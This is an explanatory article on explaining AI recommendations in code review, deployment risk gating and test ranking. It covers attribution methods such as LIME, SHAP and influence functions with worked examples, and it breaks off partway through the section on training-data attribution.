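# Explaining AI recommendations in deployment and code review: attribution, calibrated confidence and explanation detail

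## What the AI recommends and what an explanation has to answer

Many software teams now take advice from machine-learning models on whether a code change is safe to release, what is wrong with it and which tests to run first. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that studies ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. A developer who gets a warning has to fix the code, dispute the warning or wait, and a number alone is little help in choosing. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, report that engineers at Meta demand to know why a model rates their changes as risky. They call the lack of an explanation a major obstacle to using large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to rate risk.

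### From submission to release

A code change is a proposed edit to a program, which colleagues review before it joins the main code. Engineers at Meta call it a diff, but elsewhere it is usually called a pull request. Review tools show it as a series of hunks, which are continuous blocks of changed lines. For example, a developer might shorten the timeout on a network call, add a retry further down the same file, and adjust a test to match. That code change has three hunks, which a reviewer will mostly read one at a time.

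*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the route a code change takes at the company. The developer submits it with a description and a test plan, which explains how to check that it works. Colleagues comment and the developer revises, until someone accepts the change or the developer abandons it. An accepted change "lands", meaning it joins the main code. It then reaches users in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to undo it.

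AI gives advice at several points along this route, most visibly in review comments. Meta's automated reviewer, a large language model, comments on the change as a whole and on particular lines. It also accepts or rejects changes for RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that lands some changes with no human reviewer. To accept a change, the model must give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every edit in a list of safe categories, such as formatting, extra logging or the removal of unused code. Any sign of risk, such as a suspected bug or an exposed password, rules out automatic acceptance. Elsewhere, the model's verdict is only a recommendation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), developers read a model's verdict on a change and then made their own decision.

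For tests, the AI recommends an order in which to run them. A large project may have thousands of tests, and running all of them after every change is impractical, so test prioritization starts with those most likely to fail on that change. *Commit-Aware Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration* (Abbondante and Canfora, 2026) trains a model on three kinds of information: each test group's past results, how much of the program the group exercises, and what the current change touches. The model estimates each group's chance of failing, and the groups run from most to least likely to fail.

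The last decision is whether to release a code change, hold it or ask for more review. The AI's advice usually starts from a risk score, which is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the change is to cause a failure after release. Gating means holding back a change whose score passes a threshold until further checks or an exception clear it. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explain how Meta sets the threshold. At weekends, when fewer engineers are around to repair damage, the company gates the riskiest 5% of changes. The share rises to 10% when a failure would have a medium impact on users, and to 50% in periods of very heavy use such as Black Friday. A developer whose change is gated can revise it, wait for the period to end, or ask a manager for an exception.

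Gating replaces the cruder practice of a code freeze, in which Meta used to forbid all changes at sensitive times. Amazon's streaming service has also frozen code during live sport, and Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built a risk model there as an alternative. They intend the model to flag changes for a person to look at, and leave the decision to release with the engineers. RADAR instead uses Meta's risk score to decide which changes can skip prior human review. By default, a change that a person wrote can skip it only if its score is among the lowest 5% and it passes the other checks.

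Developers want reasons when a model flags their changes as risky, because most flagged changes may be harmless. Liu and colleagues estimate that about two in a thousand changes cause outages. They also cite a model that catches just over 40% of outages when it gates the riskiest tenth of changes. At those rates, the gate would stop a hundred of every thousand changes, and about one of those would have caused an outage. That is four times as many as a random hundred would include, but about ninety-nine developers would still get a warning about harmless code.

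### Four questions about one warning

Return to the developer with the shortened timeout, whose change the gate has now stopped.

A developer should probably first ask which part of their change caused the recommendation. Input attribution assigns each part or feature of the input a share of the model's output, so the developer can see whether the timeout, the retry or just the size of the change raised the score.

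The developer may also wonder which past cases the warning is based on. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to the output. A simpler method finds similar past changes and shows their outcomes, but doesn't estimate whether those changes influenced the model.

An explanation also has to answer how likely the warning is to be right. This requires calibrated confidence, which means that of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Many scores in daily use don't give this probability. A percentile ranks a change against other changes, and on the figures above, a change in the riskiest tenth is still about 99% likely to be harmless. Readers also can't infer a probability from a rating of 8 out of 10 until someone has compared such ratings with outcomes.

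An explanation also has to tell the developer what to do now. Written reasons, at whatever level of detail suits the reader, and lists of suggested actions both help with this. The panel that Meta shows beside a risky change has both. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the suggested actions are to write a fuller test plan (the existing one was two characters long), split the change into smaller ones, and find two reviewers to approve it. Counterfactual explanation is a more formal method that searches for the smallest alteration to the input that would change the output.

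This last question combines what would lower the score with what would lower the risk. An action may do the first without the second. If the developer splits a large change into three small ones and releases all three that afternoon, each may score better, though the same code reaches the same users. Counterfactuals describe how the model's score would change with different inputs, but no explanation of the model can establish whether those inputs also cause outages.

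*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (Arora, Girija and colleagues, 2025) groups the general methods in much the same way, into feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals. It adds methods that look for abstract concepts a model has learned and methods that extract if-then rules from it. These two additional groups mostly describe a model as a whole, which is more useful to the people who maintain it than to someone with one blocked change.

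### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, because its reader can judge only plausibility.

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about why a model gave a change its score. The older risk model that Abreu and colleagues describe is a logistic regression (a weighted sum of a dozen or so features, turned into a probability). It uses facts such as the number of files, the author's experience and whether a file has been involved in an outage before, but has no access to the text of the change. Suppose it gives the timeout change a high score because of the file's history, and a language model then writes that the reason is that the shorter timeout may cause retries to pile up under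 load. Reviewers would find this plausible, and it may be a fair criticism of the code, but it doesn't explain the score. A developer who restores the old timeout will find that the score has hardly changed. Abreu and colleagues point out that the same model could flag a change that only adds comments, which can never cause an outage, if an earlier change to that file had caused one.

An explanation can be true and still help nobody. One entry in Meta's panel reads, "The DRS LLM predicts high risk based on diff content," where DRS is the company's Diff Risk Score. From this, the developer learns only that the warning was based on the contents of the change.

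Good prose makes the first problem worse. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that language models' answers to programming questions were often incorrect, but users could still prefer them because they were well written. Liu and colleagues chose to highlight hunks partly to avoid this danger, since a language model might invent a written reason. They claim only that the highlighted places are worth checking, not that the highlights are faithful.

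Plausibility still has some value. Le and Le observe in *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, a survey of explainable AI in software engineering, that explanations work best when they fit the way developers already think, even where their causal accuracy is limited. A faithful explanation will not improve a decision if nobody can follow it. But an explanation that easily fits what the reader already believes increases acceptance of bad advice as much as it does of good advice.

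So a developer's reaction is weak evidence about the explanation, and researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. Self-reported trust is the trust people state in a questionnaire. Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the AI's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Gao and colleagues measured self-reported trust and agreement separately, and found that the explanations people trusted most did not produce the most agreement. They describe the ideal as calibrated trust, which lies between overtrust and undertrust.

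An example shows how agreement differs from appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI gives accept or reject advice on 100 changes and is right about 80. A developer who always follows it has 100% agreement and makes 20 mistakes. A second developer, who follows the 80 good recommendations and overrides the 20 bad ones, has 80% agreement and makes no mistakes. A third also has 80% agreement, but overrides 20 good recommendations and follows all 20 bad ones, making 40 mistakes. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the second developer from the third. For a team that wants fewer outages, appropriate reliance is the measure that matters, and measuring it requires knowing which recommendations were right.

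### What the systematic reviews found

Research on explanation developed around a narrower task than the ones above. Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, selected 24 papers from 869 search results. Software maintenance, which they defined to include quality assurance, accounted for 68% of the papers, and defect prediction alone, the task of labelling code as probably faulty or not, accounted for 44%. They found one paper on code review and none on testing. The models were mostly simple, most commonly random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees by vote) and single decision trees. Such models are comparatively easy to explain, and a yes-or-no label is easier to check than a paragraph of review.

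The 68% figure comes from a small sample, 17 of the 25 tasks that the reviewers counted across those 24 papers. Arora and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2025 survey but don't independently confirm it.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024; journal version October 2025) is a later, larger review, covering 108 papers and 23 tasks. Defect prediction still led with 19 papers, but since 2021 researchers had moved towards harder tasks, and 14 papers dealt with finding security vulnerabilities. Two papers dealt with code review. The evaluations were hard to compare because about 60% of the studies did not test their method against any other, and the papers used more than 30 different measures between them.

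Cao and colleagues also sort those measures by what they capture. "Correctness" means how faithful an explanation is to the model, and "coherence" means how well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs, which is close to plausibility. For the most common measures, they list eight studies under correctness and twenty under coherence. Some of the coherence measures compare an explanation with a known answer, such as the line that was actually vulnerable, so the twenty studies covered more than whether people liked the result. But a method can find the right line and still misreport why the model flagged the code.

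Le and Le, who ran their search in January 2026, looked at faithfulness directly. Of 59 studies, none validated it fully, 16 did so in part and 43 not at all. Validation was rarest for language models, where explanations are now most common. Only 4 of the 37 language model studies had even partial validation, compared with 12 of the other 22. Only eight studies designed or tested explanations for a specific role, such as a tester or a compliance officer. The studies are loosely related, with some on financial question answering and the control of nuclear plants, so the percentages don't describe code review tools specifically. But the results point the same way as the earlier reviews, and the finding that no study fully validated faithfulness depends little on which papers were included.

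### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests on recorded data replay past changes whose outcomes researchers already know. Abbondante and Canfora, for instance, use real faults from open-source Java projects, train on some projects and rank the tests of another. This is the easiest way to learn whether a prediction is accurate, and researchers can remove an input and rerun the test to see what it contributed. Researchers can test explanations in a similar way. Liu and colleagues asked engineers to mark the lines that had caused real outages, then counted how often the highlighted hunks contained one of those lines. A good result means that the highlights fall in useful places, but it doesn't show whether a developer would have looked at them or made a better decision after looking.

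Testing how explanations affect people's decisions requires human participants, preferably in an experiment. Gao and colleagues gave 34 participants AI advice with three levels of explanation. Because every participant saw all three, differences between people cannot easily account for the result. Such experiments are artificial, since a careless answer doesn't cause an outage. They also have to include some wrong advice, because if the AI is always right, people who agree blindly will give the same answers as people who judge the advice well.

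Deployed systems offer real stakes and very large numbers of cases, but selection makes their effects hard to judge. RADAR lands only changes that its own checks have rated safe, so we would expect those changes to cause fewer problems than the rest even if the automated review added nothing. Adams and colleagues therefore present their comparisons as observational. With gating, when a developer rewrites a change after a warning, nobody finds out whether the original would have failed, so useful and needless warnings look the same in the records. Companies also seldom introduce an explanation alone. It tends to arrive with a new model or rule, which makes its separate effect hard to see.

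Code review records show which comments developers acted on, over years and across many projects, but a developer may follow a comment because it was right or because following it was quicker than arguing. Researchers can use surveys to ask about the motive, and surveys are the natural way to find out what kind of explanation developers want and what annoys them about current ones. However, a developer who finds an explanation helpful is reporting that it seems plausible, and usually cannot know more than that.

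## Showing which inputs moved a prediction, with test ranking as the example

Input attribution can show a developer which part of a blocked change raised its score, or show someone waiting for test results why one test ran before another. Test prioritization is the easier example to follow because the models tend to be small and their features have plain meanings, such as how often a test has failed.

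### How a model learns to rank tests

A team can train a ranking model on its own records of which tests ran on each past code change and which of them failed. The team describes each pair of a change and a test by a set of features, and the model learns to estimate from those features how likely the test is to fail. It then scores every test for each new change.

Some features describe the test's past, such as its failure rate over the last 7, 14, 28 and 56 days. Others describe the change, such as the number of files and lines it touches. The rest compare the test with the change. Tests often sit in folders that mirror those of the code they check, so a test that shares much of its path with a changed file is more likely to be relevant. Similar file names and words shared by the test and the changed code also suggest relevance.

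Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, built such models for three large projects: BMW's autonomous driving software (about 6,000 tests), the code quality tool Teamscale (about 2,500), and GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software (about 17,000). The models are gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new one corrects the errors of those before it.

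One version learned from past test failures, which is the usual approach. But many teams keep test results for only a week or two, and flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, fill the records with failures unrelated to the code. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90% of 1,065 test failures were flaky. So Jungwirth and colleagues trained a second version on records of which tests and code developers had edited together, assuming that people who change a file also update the tests that check it.

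They scored each ordering by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number that fail, and T₁ to Tₘ are the positions of the failing tests in the list. If one of 100 tests fails and the model ranks it fifth, the APFD is 1 − 0.05 + 0.005, or 0.955. A random order scores about 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
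|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| The same, without failure rates as features | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Trained on tests and code edited together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Text similarity alone, no training | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The failure-trained model did best everywhere, though its lead over the version trained on joint edits was statistically significant only on GitLab. On Teamscale, matching words between the test and the changed code did almost as well as the version trained on joint edits.

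*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking of this kind that T-Technologies already uses to pick slow user-interface tests for a mobile app. On recorded data, the top 15% of the list contained 97% of the failures, and the top 0.8% (50 tests) contained 60%. A developer who sees only those 50 tests run has some reason to ask how the model chose them.

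A much smaller model is enough to show how the explanations work. Let F be 1 if a test failed recently and 0 if it didn't, and let P be 1 if the test shares a path with the change. The model is:

score = 0.1 + 0.3F + 0.2P + 0.2FP

The last term adds 0.2 only when both facts hold. Test A failed recently and shares a path with the change, so it scores 0.8. Test B also failed recently but is elsewhere in the project, so it scores 0.4 and runs after A.

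### Reading the coefficients of a logistic regression

Some models need no separate method of explanation. For a logistic regression, such as Meta's older risk model, the formula for the predicted probability p is already an explanation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Each x is a feature and each b is its coefficient. If a reference case has the value rⱼ for feature j, that feature contributes bⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) to the difference in log-odds between the case being explained and the reference case. The contributions add up exactly to that difference. The explanation is faithful because it uses the same coefficients and sums that the model uses to make the prediction.

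A coefficient is also easy to misread. Suppose "failed recently" has a coefficient of 1.4, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 4. That same coefficient raises a 1% chance of failure to about 4%, but a 50% chance to about 80%. Units matter too, because a coefficient per changed line will look tiny beside one for a yes-or-no fact, even if changes often run to hundreds of lines. The reader has to multiply it by the actual difference in lines before comparing the two.

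The larger limitation is that a plain logistic regression has no interaction term such as 0.2FP unless someone adds it. Boosted trees learn such interactions from the data, which is partly why people use them for ranking, but they have no short list of coefficients to read. LIME and SHAP help explain their predictions by changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

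LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from one case and makes many copies of it, with some features switched off or changed at random. The model being explained scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

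In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and f is the complex model. The weight π(z) is larger for copies close to the original, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps g simple.

Test A has only four possible copies: both facts true, F alone, P alone, and neither. With equal weights, the best fit is g = 0.05 + 0.4F + 0.3P. This gives A a score of 0.75 instead of the real model's 0.8, because a plain weighted sum can't reproduce the joint term. If the weight halves with each feature switched off, the coefficients become 0.43 and 0.33. As the weight on the copy with neither fact approaches zero, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0.4. All three fits describe the same model near the same test and differ only in what counts as near. That choice is usually a software default, and few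 readers of the explanation will know what it was.

Random sampling makes the problem worse because it can change which feature LIME ranks as more important, even when the model and the test stay the same. With two features LIME can try every copy, but a bug report with a hundred words has more possible copies than any computer could score, so LIME samples a few of them. Suppose the sample for test A misses the copy with P alone. The fit then gives F a coefficient of 0.3 and P one of 0.4. If the sample misses the copy with F alone instead, F gets 0.5 and P gets 0.2.

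Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, cite earlier research that found LIME's explanations unstable and traced part of the instability to its random sampling. An easy precaution is to run LIME several times with different random samples and ignore any ordering of features that changes between runs.

### Shapley values: shares that add up

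Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the idea to models, with features as the players and the score as the payoff. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have their real values and the rest have their values from a reference case.

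Starting from the reference case, we switch the features to their real values one at a time and record how far the score moves when feature i switches. The formula gives the average of that change over every possible order. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Test A has two features and therefore two orders. The reference is a test with neither fact, which scores 0.1.

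| Order | Movement from F | Movement from P |
|---|---|---|
| F first, then P | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| P first, then F | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between A's score of 0.8 and the reference score of 0.1. Shares add up exactly to this difference for any model that always gives the same score for the same input. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, call this property efficiency and list two related properties: features that contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the score gets a share of zero.

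Simpler methods don't guarantee that the shares add up. One such method removes each feature from test A on its own and measures how far the score falls. Removing F lowers the score by 0.5, and removing P lowers it by 0.4. These drops total 0.9, but the difference to be explained is only 0.7. The method counts the joint term twice, because removing either feature also removes that term.

### Why test A runs before test B

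Test B scores 0.4 against the same reference, with a share of 0.3 for F and 0 for P. Each test's shares sum to the difference between its score and the reference score, so subtracting one test's shares from the other's explains the whole gap between their scores.

| | Share of F | Share of P | Total above reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Test B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

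Most of the gap comes from the shared path. A recent failure accounts for 0.1 of it, even though both tests failed recently. This is because the joint term is worth 0.2 in test A and nothing in test B, and the Shapley method divides it equally between the two features that produce it. In this model, a recent failure counts for more when the test is also close to the change.

A developer could reasonably find this confusing, and using a different reference avoids the problem. If test B is the reference, test A differs from it only in P, so P gets the whole 0.4 and F gets nothing. This is probably the better answer to a question about two particular tests. If the reference is a test that shares a path but hasn't failed recently, F gets 0.5 and P gets nothing. F's share of the same prediction can therefore be 0, 0.4 or 0.5, and each figure is correct for its reference. An explanation that gives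 the share without the reference is incomplete.

The software often averages over a sample of ordinary cases instead of picking one. Ledel and Herbold cite research in which SHAP's results became more stable as that sample grew.

### What the shares look like in a real system

Jungwirth and colleagues give the mean SHAP value of every feature in their models. On the BMW project, the model trained on joint edits depends most on shared path parts (1.5), the number of files in the change (1.4) and how often a file changed in the past week (1.0). These values are presumably in log-odds, the scale on which boosted trees usually add up their results, because a difference in probability can't exceed 1.

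The number of files is an odd feature to find near the top, since it is the same for every test that the model ranks for a given change. It can raise or lower the scores of all the tests, but it can change their order only by combining with other features, as F did between tests A and B. On GitLab, the number of lines added, which is also the same for every test, has the largest value (0.82) in the same kind of model. If a tool showed only the largest share for the top test, a developer might learn that the change is big, which is just as true for the bottom test. Subtracting one test's shares from another's removes what they have in common and shows which features account for the difference between their scores.

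The published averages also allow a rough check of whether the shares reflect what the models depend on. In the failure-trained model, the mean SHAP values of the five failure-rate features sum to about 0.4 on BMW, 1.2 on Teamscale and 1.6 on GitLab. Retraining without those features lowered the APFD by 0.01 on BMW, 0.11 on Teamscale and 0.10 on GitLab. Summing averages is crude, and a retrained model can compensate with other features, but by both measures failure history matters least on BMW.

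A large share doesn't mean that the model is right to use the feature. In BMW's failure-trained model, the similarity between a test's name and the changed files' names has the highest mean value, at 1.7. Plyusnin and colleagues tried a similar feature at T-Technologies, and it made the ranking worse, lowering the APFD from 0.95 to 0.90. They blame typing errors, abbreviations and similar names that often didn't indicate a real dependency. SHAP can show that a model relies on names, but finding out whether it should requires a test on recorded failures.

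A feature can also matter much more for the score than for the order. Abbondante and Canfora retrained their models without any information about the current change. On one project, the boosted-tree model's F1 score, which combines how many failures it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.02. Their measure of overall ordering fell only from 0.55 to 0.50, because past results and coverage were still enough to order the tests sensibly, but the time to the first failure got much worse. They had only four usable test projects, too few for their statistical test to reach the usual threshold whatever the data, but such a large drop in F1 is hard to attribute to chance.

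### Extending the method to language models

A prompt has no feature columns, so someone first has to divide it into parts. For a code change, these might be the description, the test plan and each hunk. The method then removes some parts, runs the language model again and measures how much the answer changes. For hunks, it may be better to restore the old lines than to delete the text, because the result is a change that somebody could have submitted.

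If the model returns a risk score, that score can serve as v(S), but if it returns text, the method needs a way to measure the difference between two texts as a number. Naudot and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close it is to the embedding of the answer for the full prompt. They use an empty prompt as the reference.

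The main expense is the number of times the model has to run. Naudot and colleagues compare several ways of limiting it, with these results for a prompt of ten parts:

| Method | Model runs for n parts | Runs for 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, run afresh for each part | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 |
| Every combination, with answers stored and reused | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Combinations within a sliding window of three neighbours | 2³ × (n − 2) | 64 |
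| Removing one part at a time | n + 1 | 11 |

With twenty parts, even the second method needs more than a million runs. The sliding window needs far fewer, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares add up, and it can miss parts that matter jointly when they are far apart, such as a fix in the first hunk that depends on a line in the ninth. In a trial on short medical prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for a likely disease, the shares from single removals agreed least consistently with the full calculation, and those from the sliding window fell in between.

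Language models also tend to answer the same prompt differently each time, so the shares may not add up correctly. In the calculation for test A, the score with F alone appears twice, once as a gain for F and once as the starting point for P. Normally the two cancel. If the model returns 0.4 the first time and 0.5 the second, the shares are 0.4 and 0.25, which total 0.65 instead of 0.7. Reusing the first answer fixes the total, but as Naudot and colleagues point out, it may also give users the impression that the model is more consistent than it is. Averaging several runs makes the shares steadier, but it costs more and still doesn't make them add up exactly.

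*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to programming with a tool called FeatureSHAP. Earlier tools gave a share to each token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes as a unit. FeatureSHAP groups tokens into pieces that a developer would recognise, such as a requirement in a specification or a statement in a function. This makes the result easier to read and takes much less computation, because a prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight such pieces, which have 256 combinations. The tool can also sample from the combinations instead of running them all. Unlike methods that use a model's attention weights, it needs no access to the model's internals.

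Researchers tested FeatureSHAP with four language models on two tasks, writing code from a description and summarising existing code. They added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give that sentence a share near zero. FeatureSHAP gave it an average share of between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the task and the model, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 when shares were assigned at random.

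Random shares are a weak baseline, so a second test used a stronger one and a harder distraction. The inserted text came from another prompt in the same collection, and the new baseline was a language model, GPT-5-mini, that guessed the shares from reading the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP usually gave the inserted text a share of exactly zero, while GPT-5-mini tended to give it one or two per cent. Their average shares were close, however, and GPT-5-mini's was lower in three of the eight combinations of task and model.

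That result shows that a method can pass this kind of test without measuring anything about the model. GPT-5-mini never ran the model it was explaining, and could do well just by noticing that a passage was out of place. The test also checks only that irrelevant text gets a low share. It can't check whether the high shares went to the right parts, because nobody knows independently which parts those are. The stronger argument for FeatureSHAP is that it reruns the model with parts of the input missing.

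In the journal version, which has the same title, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that FeatureSHAP produces an explanation within a few seconds and is substantially faster and cheaper than token-level tools. That would be fast enough for a developer waiting on a review comment, but probably not for scoring thousands of tests one by one.

### Correlated features and the step to causes

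Unlike F and P in the example, real features often overlap. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score if either the test's path or its name matches the change, and in one project the two always match together. Each gets a share of 0.2. Someone who sees several features ranked above them may conclude that the test's location hardly matters, when it is worth 0.4. Grouping related features and giving the group one share is often more informative. Vitale and colleagues list overlap among their own limitations, since a function's name, documentation and body contain much the same information.

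Overlap between features can also force the model to score cases that couldn't exist. Jungwirth and colleagues use failure rates over the past 7 days and the past 14. A test that failed in the past 7 days also failed in the past 14, but a method that resets one feature and keeps the other can create a test that failed in the past 7 days and not in the past 14. No such test appeared in the training data, so the model's score for it may be close to arbitrary, yet that score goes into the average. Ledel and Herbold cite research showing that someone can exploit this by building a model that behaves well on altered inputs and badly on real ones, and that LIME was the more vulnerable of the two methods.

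Even a correctly calculated share doesn't establish what broke the test. If somebody moved test A to an unrelated folder, P would become 0 and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but any fault in the code would remain.

Jungwirth and colleagues found a less artificial case among the changes on which their model trained on joint edits did worse than chance. On GitLab there were 25 such changes, and in every one the failing test had already been failing on the main branch before the change arrived. A model that uses failure history would probably have ranked such a test near the top. That prediction would have been correct, and an explanation that attributed it mostly to recent failures would have been faithful, but the developer could still have wasted time looking for a fault in the change, which had not caused the failure.

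Finding the cause of a test failure takes a different procedure, in which the developer runs the test several times without the change and several times with it, in case the test is flaky. If it consistently passes without the change and consistently fails with it, the change is responsible. Attribution can help the developer decide which tests to check this way.

### What people made of the explanations

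In 2022, Ledel and Herbold planned the largest comparison of LIME and SHAP in this area. It used a language model that sorts reports from open-source projects into bugs and everything else, such as feature requests. Three of the researchers rated both explanations for each report side by side, without seeing whether the model was right. They judged whether the highlighted words were related to the prediction, were unambiguous, belonged together in context, and offered insight into how the model worked. They scored each judgement +1, 0 or −1.

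The finished study covered 3,090 reports. The raters found both methods reasonable but rated SHAP higher, mainly because its highlights were less ambiguous and kept more of their context. The University of Passau reports that bugs were no easier to explain than other reports, and that the model used explainable signals for both. The researchers had expected bugs to be easier because they thought the model would detect signs of a bug and classify everything else as not a bug. The raters often disagreed about the same explanation.

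SHAP's advantage may come partly from presentation. LIME highlighted single words, while the version of SHAP in the study could highlight fragments of sentences, and a word like "fail" is harder to interpret without the words around it. The comparison would have been fairer if both methods had used the same units. The result supports Vitale and colleagues' decision to explain whole requirements and statements, but the ratings measure only plausibility, because the raters could not see which words the model had used.

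Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, mostly doctoral and master's students from their own academic network. Seven worked in industry. Participants typically rated the six explanations they saw 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. To rate faithfulness, they judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important, which they could do only from their own idea of what should matter. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlooking the rest. The survey couldn't show how often that would happen, because it collected opinions and didn't record whether anyone accepted bad code.

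In work on test ranking, Jungwirth and colleagues calculated SHAP values to learn why one of their models handled noisy training data better, and Abbondante and Canfora used feature importance to support their choice of inputs. Both studies evaluated the rankings on recorded data, without developers. An experiment to test whether seeing each input's share of the prediction helps developers use a ranked list would need to give some developers the list alone and others the list with the shares. It would also need to include failures that the change didn't cause and record how long each group took to tell them from failures that it did.

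## Tracing a recommendation to past examples and training data

Suppose the gate blocks the developer's change to shorten a timeout, and a panel beside the warning mentions a similar change that caused an outage in March. The March change may be the reason for the warning, depending on how the tool found it, but most readers would assume that it is.

Training-data attribution is a causal claim that the model would have scored today's change differently if the March change had not been in its training data. Similarity search would return the same March change even if the company replaced its risk model with random scores. Some tools retrieve past documents and put them in a language model's prompt, but the model may not use them. Others turn old review comments into written rules, which a model applies to new code.

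| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This training example changed the output | Retraining without the example, or an estimate of the result | Whether the example was correct, or relevant to today's code |
| This training text resembles the output | A similarity score | Whether the text affected the model |
| This document was in the prompt | A log of the prompt | Whether the answer would differ without it |
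| This rule came from that past review | A link saved when the rule was written | Whether the rule keeps the reviewer's point, and whether it changed the answer |

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the data that shaped a model from the sources that support its output. It cites research on factual questions in which influential training examples did not state the fact and had only taught the model what kind of answer to expect. An influential example can therefore look irrelevant, and the apparent source of an answer may have had no effect.

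### The effect of removing one training example

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected a recommendation is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For a logistic regression with a dozen features, like Meta's older risk model, a team could probably do this for any example a developer asked about. Retraining a large language model for each question costs far too much, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function.

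Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, which are numbers, to make the total loss as small as possible. The loss ℓₖ measures the model's error on example k, and its gradient ∇ℓₖ gives the slope with respect to each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and describes its curvature. At the trained parameters, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero.

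Deleting example k takes its gradient out of the sum, so the remaining loss has a gradient of −∇ℓₖ and its minimum is somewhere else. Newton's method estimates where by dividing the gradient by the curvature and stepping downhill:

change in θ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

Strictly, the step should use the curvature of the remaining examples. The influence function keeps the Hessian of the full data, so one inverse serves for every example. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query q, such as the recommendation to be explained, gives the effect on that query:

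change in loss on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

If the result is positive, removing the example would raise the loss, so the example had helped the model to produce that output.

A line through the origin, y = wx, is simple enough to check by hand. For the points (1,1), (2,2) and (1,3), with a loss of ½(y − wx)² each, the best slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 8/6 = 4/3. The Hessian is the sum of x², or 6. At this slope, the gradient of the third point's loss is −1 × (3 − 4/3) = −5/3. The predicted change in slope from removing that point is this gradient divided by 6, or −0.278. Retraining on the other two points gives a slope of 1, an actual change of −0.333.

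The estimate is too small because its Hessian still includes the removed third point's contribution of 1. The two remaining points have a curvature of 5, and dividing −5/3 by 5 gives −0.333. This Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic in the slope.

| Point removed | Gradient of its loss | Predicted change in slope | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/3 | +0.056 | +0.067 |
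| (2,2) | 4/3 | +0.222 | +0.667 |
| (1,3) | −5/3 | −0.278 | −0.333 |

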